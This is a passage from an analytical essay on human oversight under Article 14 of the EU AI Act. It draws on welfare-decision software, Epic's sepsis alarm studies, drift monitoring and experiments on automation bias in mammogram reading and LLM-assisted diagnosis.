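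A check built into the software can still be a poor one, because two officials can approve a refusal without reading it almost as easily as one can. Holding files also causes delay, which is serious for a family with no money, so the software should show how long each file has waited and alert a manager. The authority still has to supply the second official and give her enough time. A sensible provider would therefore build the hold and specify in the instructions what the authority must do to make it work.

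Sometimes the provider can't build the hold, for example because the authority sends letters through its own older software. The provider could still have its system record each second review and list the refusals that lack one. That would not stop a wrong letter from going out, but the authority could find it the next morning.

For the pump, a comparable measure would be a second confirmation of any unusually large dose. A family wrongly refused benefits may win an appeal after weeks of hardship, but insulin can't be removed once the patient has received it. Relying on an instruction alone is therefore much harder to defend for the pump than for the welfare system, and the pump itself should withhold the dose until someone confirms it. Usability tests would need to establish whether a tired patient can follow the confirmation screen.

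### In the loop or on the loop

AESIA adds "human in command" as a more general level alongside the human in the loop and the human on the loop. It means that people remain ultimately responsible for the system and its critical decisions, and it always applies. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually also recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many decisions to approve, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. It chooses a human in the loop for both examples.

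Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take almost the opposite view of the overseer's role. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect or stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. This definition fits a human on the loop. An official who must click "approve" on every award and does it without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. A well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better.

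The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of a person "on the loop". For AESIA, that person can only reverse a result after the system has acted. Baum and Laux also include a person who watches in real time and can stop a decision before it takes effect, and one who sets limits in advance. If the welfare system showed each refusal to an official and sent it two days later unless the official objected, they would call that official on the loop. AESIA's worry about irreversible harm would matter less, since the official could act before the family received anything.

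Disagreement remains over whether the person who approves decisions can also oversee them. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn that someone involved in a process may lack the critical distance to judge it. They cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even though the decisions were formally theirs.

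The claim that oversight is always an on-the-loop role goes too far as a reading of the Act. Article 14(4)(b) particularly concerns systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, so the person who decides can evidently be an overseer. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires measures that prevent any action until two people have confirmed the match, which puts those people in the loop. Baum and Laux do say that they aim to offer useful categories, not to interpret the Act's own terms. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that watching a system without taking part in its decisions can make it harder to stay alert.

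Their warning is still useful to a provider. An official who validates 200 awards in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and is unlikely to notice that refusals have doubled in one district. Baum and Laux suggest layers of oversight, in which someone not involved in the individual decisions reviews the overall pattern. For the welfare system, the provider could build an approval step for the official and a separate screen where a supervisor can see refusal rates by district and suspend the system. AESIA's recommendation covers the approval step well but gives the provider little reason to build the supervisor's screen.

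The automatic pump from AESIA's companion guide needs a different arrangement. The doctor could set a maximum dose in advance, and the patient, who may be the only person present when something goes wrong, would need to be able to stop delivery. Neither would approve individual doses. Such a pump looks like a poor choice for a high-risk use under AESIA's recommendation. But with some systems, waiting for approval is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar changes overnight might be worse off if a doctor had to approve each dose.

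### Whether deployers must carry out the measures

Safeguards that a provider hands over work only if the deployer carries them out. According to AESIA's summary of Article 14(3), the provider supplies the measures and "the deployer must implement them". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Agents*, writing that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". If they are right, a provider that puts the second look in its manual has given families almost no protection.

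They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but argue that this general duty does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, plus suspending use when a risk appears. They think deployers' only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people.

Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition, supports the opposite conclusion. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Under Article 13(3)(d), those instructions must contain the oversight measures referred to in Article 14. An authority that ignores the second look is therefore not following the instructions. Gardhouse and her co-authors do not address Article 13(3)(d) in their argument about deployers, though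 it is the main obstacle to their conclusion.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary support, which for the second look would include enough time. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The welfare authority may decide which official takes the second look, or have a regional office do it for several towns. It probably may not skip the second look, because the freedom is preserved for the purpose of implementing the provider's measures.

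In the welfare case, Article 27 also requires a public authority to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the authority implements the oversight measures according to the instructions. The European Commission has consulted on a template for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Article 27 does not impose this duty on a hospital using the pump, because the assessment covers only Annex III systems.

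The best argument for Gardhouse and colleagues is that using a product according to its instructions normally means operating it correctly, and a provider cannot use a manual to make a customer create a new department. A court might agree if a provider demanded something extravagant, since Article 26(1) requires only "appropriate" measures. Their concern is stronger for AI agents, the subject of their article, because agents carry out long tasks with little supervision and may need much more elaborate oversight than a second official.

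The deployer's duty is also only as precise as the instructions. An instruction such as "Users should take appropriate care with refusals" is so vague that an authority can hardly follow it or an inspector enforce it. A provider that wants its measure to bind should write that, before any refusal is sent, an official who has not worked on the application must examine the file and record whether she agrees.

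## A hospital sepsis alarm and the duty to show limits and anomalies

Vague wording also undermines point (a) of Article 14(4). Overseers cannot understand a system's limits or notice anomalies if the provider sums up its performance in one flattering figure. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm in the patient-record software of the US company Epic Systems, is a well-studied example. The AI Act does not cover its use in American hospitals, so the case is evidence only of what overseers need. In the EU, similar software would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

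Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Version 1 of the model, released in 2018, combined items from the patient's record, such as test results and medication, into a score from 0 to 100. It updated the score about every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

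### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of version 1 in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

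Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the team found 0.63. An AUROC compares pairs of patients and does not measure how often alarms are correct, so Tech Brew (2021) mistakenly reported that the model was correct 63% of the time. At Michigan's threshold, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases.

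Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that the model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. He called Epic's analysis less useful to hospitals and patients, but did not call it wrong. According to Tech Brew, Epic replied that the test lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals must do before deployment. Under the Act, that reply would count against a provider whose instructions did not make local tuning a condition of use.

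### What one alarm is worth

A nurse who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags), its specificity (the share of other patients it doesn't flag) and how common sepsis is. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% for the Michigan test. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

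| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. Most patients don't have sepsis, so a false-alarm rate of 17% among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, about one in 26 of the same model's alarms would be correct, so a provider cannot give a single figure that applies to all wards.

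The nurse learns even less when there is no alarm. A patient's risk of sepsis is 7% before the model runs and still nearly 6% if it raises no alarm. Anyone who assumes that patients without an alarm don't have sepsis will miss two in three sepsis cases.

Many of the correct alarms also gave doctors no new information. In the Michigan test, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

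In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this weakness in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also removed scores from after clinicians had begun ordering tests or treatment. They attribute such drops to "label leakage", in which a model uses signs that clinicians already suspect the disease. Records also contain little data early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall. Only the last figure describes the alarm's value as an early warning, though a provider could truthfully advertise any of the three.

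### Version 2

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic released a rebuilt model, version 2, in August 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune version 2 on data from their own past patients. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using version 2 and more than 100 still using version 1.

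Version 1 has continued to perform poorly in outside tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, the alarm had a sensitivity of 14.7%, and half of the sepsis cases it flagged were flagged after onset. Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review largely covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has built-in tools for local tuning.

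The newer evidence partly supports Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned version 2. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat version 1 at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

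The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned version 2 at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour. The number of false alarms for every true one rose from six to 24. The per-patient method ignores false alarms that come more than eight hours before onset, and patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. Staff receive alarms one at a time, so the hourly figure is probably closer to their experience.

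A sepsis alarm can be worth having even if most of its alerts are false. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. This finding applies to such systems in general, not to Epic's model specifically, but it is a reason to explain an imperfect alarm properly rather than simply remove it.

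### Limits an overseer can act on

These studies suggest four kinds of information that a provider should give under "capacities and limitations". The wording in the last column is illustrative.

| Information | Evidence | Wording an overseer could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Performance by site | To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another 37 (Wong, Currey and colleagues) | "Do not copy another hospital's threshold. Test yours on local records first." |
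| Performance by subgroup | 32% of patients over 69 without sepsis set off a false alarm, against 9% of those aged 34 to 69 (Tuttle and colleagues) | "Expect many more alarms for patients over 69. About one in seven is right." |
| Conditions of validity | Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour without a complete blood count (Wong, Currey and colleagues) | "No blood count, no reliable score. Assess the patient as if there were no alarm." |
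| Known failure types | Version 1 performed no better than chance before staff began to act (Kamran and colleagues) | "Do not wait for an alarm if you suspect sepsis." |

Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems occurred in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out of the test. A low score in that hour looks reassuring but is uninformative. The alarm screen should therefore show this warning next to the patient's name, because nobody will look it up in a manual during an emergency.

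Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences between subgroups by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what each group's sepsis rate would explain. Tuttle and colleagues found a clearly lower AUROC in patients over 69, but the share of correct alarms was only slightly lower because sepsis is more common at that age. They also found a sensitivity of 35% in patients under 34, but this was based on only 54 cases, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. A provider should state the number of cases behind each subgroup figure, or overseers will read too much into results from small groups.

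Site information can also help a hospital decide whether to use the system at all. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre would want to know this before buying the system.

### Noticing that something has changed

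Even good documentation describes the system only as it was when the provider tested it. Patients, laboratory equipment and treatment habits change afterwards, and these changes, which engineers call drift, can make a model worse without any visible fault. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 and found that none of those concerning AI-specific risks explicitly addresses a shift in the data. A provider still can't reasonably ignore drift, because Article 9 covers foreseeable risks, a change in a hospital's patients is foreseeable, and point (a) itself mentions "unexpected performance".

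Responsibility for drift can also end up in the wrong department. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks and puts drift detection under robustness, not human oversight. That is a reasonable way to organise engineering work, but point (a) would achieve little if only the engineers saw the results.

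The simplest safeguard is to check the inputs. Laboratories report lactate, a blood value that doctors use to assess sepsis, in one of two units that differ by a factor of about nine. If a laboratory switches units and the software does not detect the change, a healthy patient can appear gravely ill. The software should reject impossible values, detect when a data feed has stopped, and show "no score" instead of calculating one from incomplete data.

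A provider can also flag patients unlike those in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. One method measures how far a patient's combination of values lies from the average training patient, allowing for values that normally rise together. A fast pulse with a fever is common, but a fast pulse with a very low temperature may be unusual even if each value often appears separately in the training data. The provider could set the limit to flag 1% of the training patients. If the software starts flagging 5% of new admissions, the incoming data has changed. However, the score may still be accurate for a flagged patient, and the method may miss a new disease that produces familiar values.

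In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert each day. Three weeks later, the daily figure was 21%.

The population stability index, a common measure of drift, can express the size of this change. It compares each group's share of patients before and after. For each group, one subtracts the old share from the new and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these products.

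| Group | Before | After | Difference | Logarithm of after ÷ before | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.09 | 0.21 | +0.12 | +0.847 | 0.102 |
| No alert | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.12 | −0.141 | 0.017 |
| Index | | | | | 0.119 |

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating and higher values as a major change. By that rule, a doubling of the alert rate is only just worth investigating. A week earlier, when the rate was already 15%, the index would have been 0.03, too low to prompt an investigation. A provider would normally divide the scores into about ten bands, which reveals more than two groups do, but it should still test its limits on past events instead of adopting the rule of thumb. For these hospitals, a simple chart of the weekly alert rate would have shown the change sooner. Any limit just above the usual 9% to 10%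 would have caught the 11% recorded in the week after the first case. A single hospital's figures fluctuate more, so its limits would have to be wider.

Neither method shows whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. An upstream supplier can also cause a similar jump in alerts by changing its model without notice. Someone has to investigate the cause and be able to act on it. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. A provider that builds in a pause function should also specify how staff should screen for sepsis while alerts are paused.

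To check whether the model has become less accurate, the hospital has to compare its predictions with outcomes. Each month, the software could show how many flagged patients developed sepsis and how many sepsis cases occurred without an alarm. The alarm can distort this comparison. It may prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers count those orders when they apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to records, so a flagged patient becomes more likely to count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2. A more reliable check is to have a doctor review a random sample of records, including those of patients without an alarm, and decide who had sepsis without first seeing the scores.

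### When there are too many alarms

A provider might respond to missed cases by lowering the threshold. The model would then catch more of them, but at the price of more false alarms, and staff have limited time. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 24 false ones cost two hours for every true one. Nurses who learn that most alarms are wrong will sensibly give each one less attention, and so become more likely to dismiss the true one. (The opposite error, accepting a single recommendation too readily, is the main risk in mammogram reading.)

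Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Under IEC 62682, the international standard for managing alarms in such industries, a signal should be an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. For each proposed alarm, engineers record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. The standard's benchmarks for one operator are an average of about six alarms an hour and a manageable maximum of about 12 an hour. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

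The standard does not apply to hospital software, and its numbers do not transfer well. A hospital with 300 patients and an alert rate of 9% has 27 alerts a day, far below the benchmark even if one person received them all. But a control-room operator's main job is to watch the plant, while a nurse has to leave one patient to check on another. The standard's definition of an alarm is more useful. An alert about a patient already receiving the right antibiotics requires no response, so it would not be an alarm under IEC 62682. The software could show it as a note in the record instead.

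Muting repeated alarms is a more doubtful remedy. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it because silencing alerts for eight hours after each one substantially reduced the total number in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alarms closer to the onset of sepsis. Their result comes from an untuned model at one hospital network, but the same thing could plausibly happen at any hospital. A provider could instead mute only repeats at a similar score and let the alarm sound again if the score rises sharply. It would have to test that rule on past patients and count both the sepsis cases the rule hides and the alarms it prevents.

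### Failures that nobody can see at the bedside

Even with few alarms and clear warnings, a doctor on the ward could not have discovered what the Michigan team found. Suppose she sees 20 new patients a week and 7% of them develop sepsis. After seven weeks she has seen about ten cases. If the alarm caught three of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%. She may also never hear about patients who fell ill after leaving her ward. One could therefore object that point (a) requires the impossible, because individuals would have to detect a failure that is visible only in data from many patients.

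The objection is sound if the doctor is the only overseer. But Article 14(4) refers to "natural persons", in the plural, and does not require them all to have the same view of the system. A hospital could assign a second overseer, perhaps from its quality department, to follow the alert rate, the missed cases and each ward's results instead of individual alarms. Baum and Laux propose layered oversight of this kind, and Wong, Cao and colleagues suggest that a hospital's own AI governance could help monitor such systems. With 2,552 cases instead of ten, the Michigan team could measure sensitivity to within about two percentage points.

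The second overseer needs the authority to change the threshold or pause the alarm, and ward staff need a way to report anomalies to that person. Nurses raised the problem at Michigan in 2020, and a monthly table would have been too late. The doctor still needs the warnings on her screen, because someone who sees only totals cannot save a patient whose alarm never sounded.

The provider therefore has to build two views of the same system. For the aggregate view, it has to store every score, including those that set off no alarm, and link them to later diagnoses. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, so many would probably never do this if the provider left it to them.

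Even with a good dashboard, a small hospital may not have enough cases to measure the alarm's sensitivity precisely. With 30 sepsis cases a year, a measured sensitivity of 33% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The provider can pool results from many hospitals, and Article 72 already requires it to collect and analyse data on how its high-risk systems perform after sale. It should report the pooled figures to each hospital along with the local ones, since a model that works well on average may still be failing at a particular hospital.

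## AI-assisted mammogram reading and the tendency to over-rely

Article 14(4)(b) deals with people's tendency to accept a system's output too readily. Some of the best evidence of this tendency comes from experiments with mammograms (X-rays of the breast), because researchers can pick images whose correct reading they already know and attach wrong advice to some of them. In the EU, software that assesses mammograms would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The experiments did not test compliance with the Act, so they are evidence only of how overseers behave.

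### The 2023 experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

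| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave the right category for only five or six of the 12 images where the AI suggested the wrong one. The inexperienced readers did so for two or three. When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no benefit from experience.

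These figures don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start were there to establish its credibility. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital would accept. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone, and part of the gap could come from harder images. The percentages count any wrong category as an error, whether or not it would have changed the patient's care. The result for very experienced readers rests on 60 decisions, 12 by each of five people.

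### Later trials

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared each reader's work with and without Lunit, a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in the UK, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the software, which had missed the cancer in 14 of them. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers detected to five or six.

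The software's false alarms did not do the same harm. In another 14 cases, the software marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, yet the share of these cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But vendors can't simply have the software mark more places, because readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over one with none.

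Less experienced readers may be worse at dismissing an AI's false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

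Since 2023 researchers have also tested advice from language models, which give doctors reasoned text instead of a category or a mark. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about twice as large.

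Participants could choose whether to use the AI advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, far more than a warning in a manual. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem of over-reliance.

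### Why people accept wrong advice

One explanation is that people stop searching once they have an answer. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers the software had missed, compared with 0.47 without the software. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes this as a contraction of the visual search. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by almost half. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, so an interface that only makes them look longer may not help much.

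A shift in attention can also be useful. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and RSNA reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This shift is harmful when the cancer is in an area the AI has not flagged.

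Anchoring is a different mechanism, in which people who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little. A radiologist who would have chosen category 4 on her own may settle on 3 after seeing a suggested 2, even if she examines the whole image carefully.

Trust also grows over long runs of correct output. This is reasonable, since a system that has been right 500 times deserves more trust than a new one, but it leaves the reader least prepared for an error. Visual search experiments suggest how large the effect could be. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in only 1%. A laboratory test with many wrong suggestions may therefore make errors easier to notice than they would be in a clinic.

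Time pressure makes all of this worse, because accepting a suggestion is faster than checking it. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of the Pakistani trial, also lists fatigue during long shifts and diffusion of responsibility, in which each party relies on the other to catch mistakes. The trial did not test these causes separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent, confident text could also strengthen the bias, but calls this plausible rather than proven.

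### What a provider can build in

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends that readers form their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. A provider can enforce this by hiding the suggestion until the radiologist has saved a category. The software can then log the radiologist's initial category, the AI's suggestion and the radiologist's final category.

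The evidence for having clinicians give their view first is mixed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which 70 clinicians and an AI assessed cases independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of both views. Accuracy did not differ significantly between clinicians who gave their view first and those who saw the AI's first. But the order should matter most when the AI is wrong, so a trial in which the AI is usually right would hardly show the effect.

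Recording a reader's first answer does not stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed the category, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including a finding they had overlooked and greater trust in the AI. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, whose agreement had made them more confident without making them look again. Still, the log would let a hospital see how often readers abandon a correct first answer, which no other countermeasure shows as directly.

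Prompts that force a moment's thought have some experimental support. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked members of the public to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than people who saw it immediately with an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A radiologist reading a hundred mammograms in a session would soon click through a prompt that appeared each time. The provider could show it only at risky moments. For instance, when she lowers her own category to match the software's, the prompt could ask her to mark the finding she now considers harmless.

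Dratsch suggests showing how confident the system is. Lunit did show a score beside each mark, and that may be why false marks did so little harm. In one healthy case the scores were 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. For a missed cancer, however, there may be no mark and so no score to doubt. A provider could fill this gap with a figure for the whole image, such as how many cancers later appeared among 1,000 similar images without a mark. The figure needs a clear label, since Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. (Whether explanations reduce over-reliance is a question for the credit-scoring case.)

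A provider can also design the software to show advice only when it is likely to improve a decision. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied such a feature in German breast screening, among more than 460,000 women. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The alert can't be credited with the whole difference, because the study did not assign women to the two groups at random and the software also labelled some images as normal in advance. Radiologists who know about the alert can also infer from its absence that the software does not strongly disagree, and they may relax.

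### Deliberate errors

AESIA's oversight guide gives training and a "forced error" mode as two measures for point (b). The provider builds a function that deliberately generates some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the welfare example, an official has to do the same with an amount of aid that doesn't fit the family's income and needs.

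AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This is clearly right for the pump. But staff in a test environment usually know they are being watched, so the results show how well they perform when they try, and are less useful for judging how they perform in the last hour of a night shift.

Airports test baggage screeners during live work. Scanner software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb, which EU aviation security rules call a fictional threat image, into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener reports it, a message then reveals the test, and she checks the real bag. The software records how many fictional threats she finds. The pictures also make threats seem less rare, which should help keep screeners alert.

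The method works because the screener is corrected before the bag moves on. It also tests something narrower than automation bias, since the screener has to find a hidden object but doesn't have to overrule a machine that has marked the bag safe. Giving a radiologist false advice about a current patient's mammogram would be hard to justify, because the radiologist could miss the correction or stay anchored to the false category.

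A safer version would use an old mammogram with a known outcome. The software would place it among the day's cases under an invented name, attach a wrong suggestion, and remove the case before anyone could send a letter. No current patient's diagnosis would depend on the reading. This goes further than AESIA's advice and has drawbacks. Test cases take radiologists' time, an invented patient could end up in real records, and staff who feel tricked may start to distrust good suggestions. The hospital should therefore tell radiologists that such cases exist, without saying when they will appear. With 100 test cases a year, a department could estimate how often its radiologists catch wrong suggestions to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to judge individuals.

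### Whether awareness is enough

Point (b) requires only awareness, but on the evidence so far, people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Pesapane adds that automation bias, unlike fatigue, is hard to notice in oneself.

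Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that point (b) anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it. He cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises two other problems. The causes of the bias don't match the legal division of responsibility between provider and deployer. For example, the provider designs the interface, but the hospital decides how many images a radiologist reads in an hour. The bias is also hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have concluded.

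The reply to this criticism is that point (b) must be read with Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight. If a provider's own tests show that readers accept four out of five wrong suggestions despite a warning, the provider can hardly call the readers' oversight effective. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias also supports this reading.

A provider could argue that the legislators chose the word "aware", and that a court should not use a general paragraph to turn a modest duty into a demanding one. That argument may succeed against the claim that the Act guarantees unbiased overseers. It is much weaker as an excuse for not testing or for ignoring a bad result, because Article 9 separately requires the provider to deal with foreseeable risks.

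Testing also solves part of the problem of proof, because the researchers know the right answer to each test case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure can overstate the bias, because some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. A provider should have comparable readers assess the same images with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Comparing the results with no advice and with wrong advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does.

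### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

All these countermeasures could do harm if the system is usually right and the doctor is often wrong. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. On 304 very difficult published cases, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

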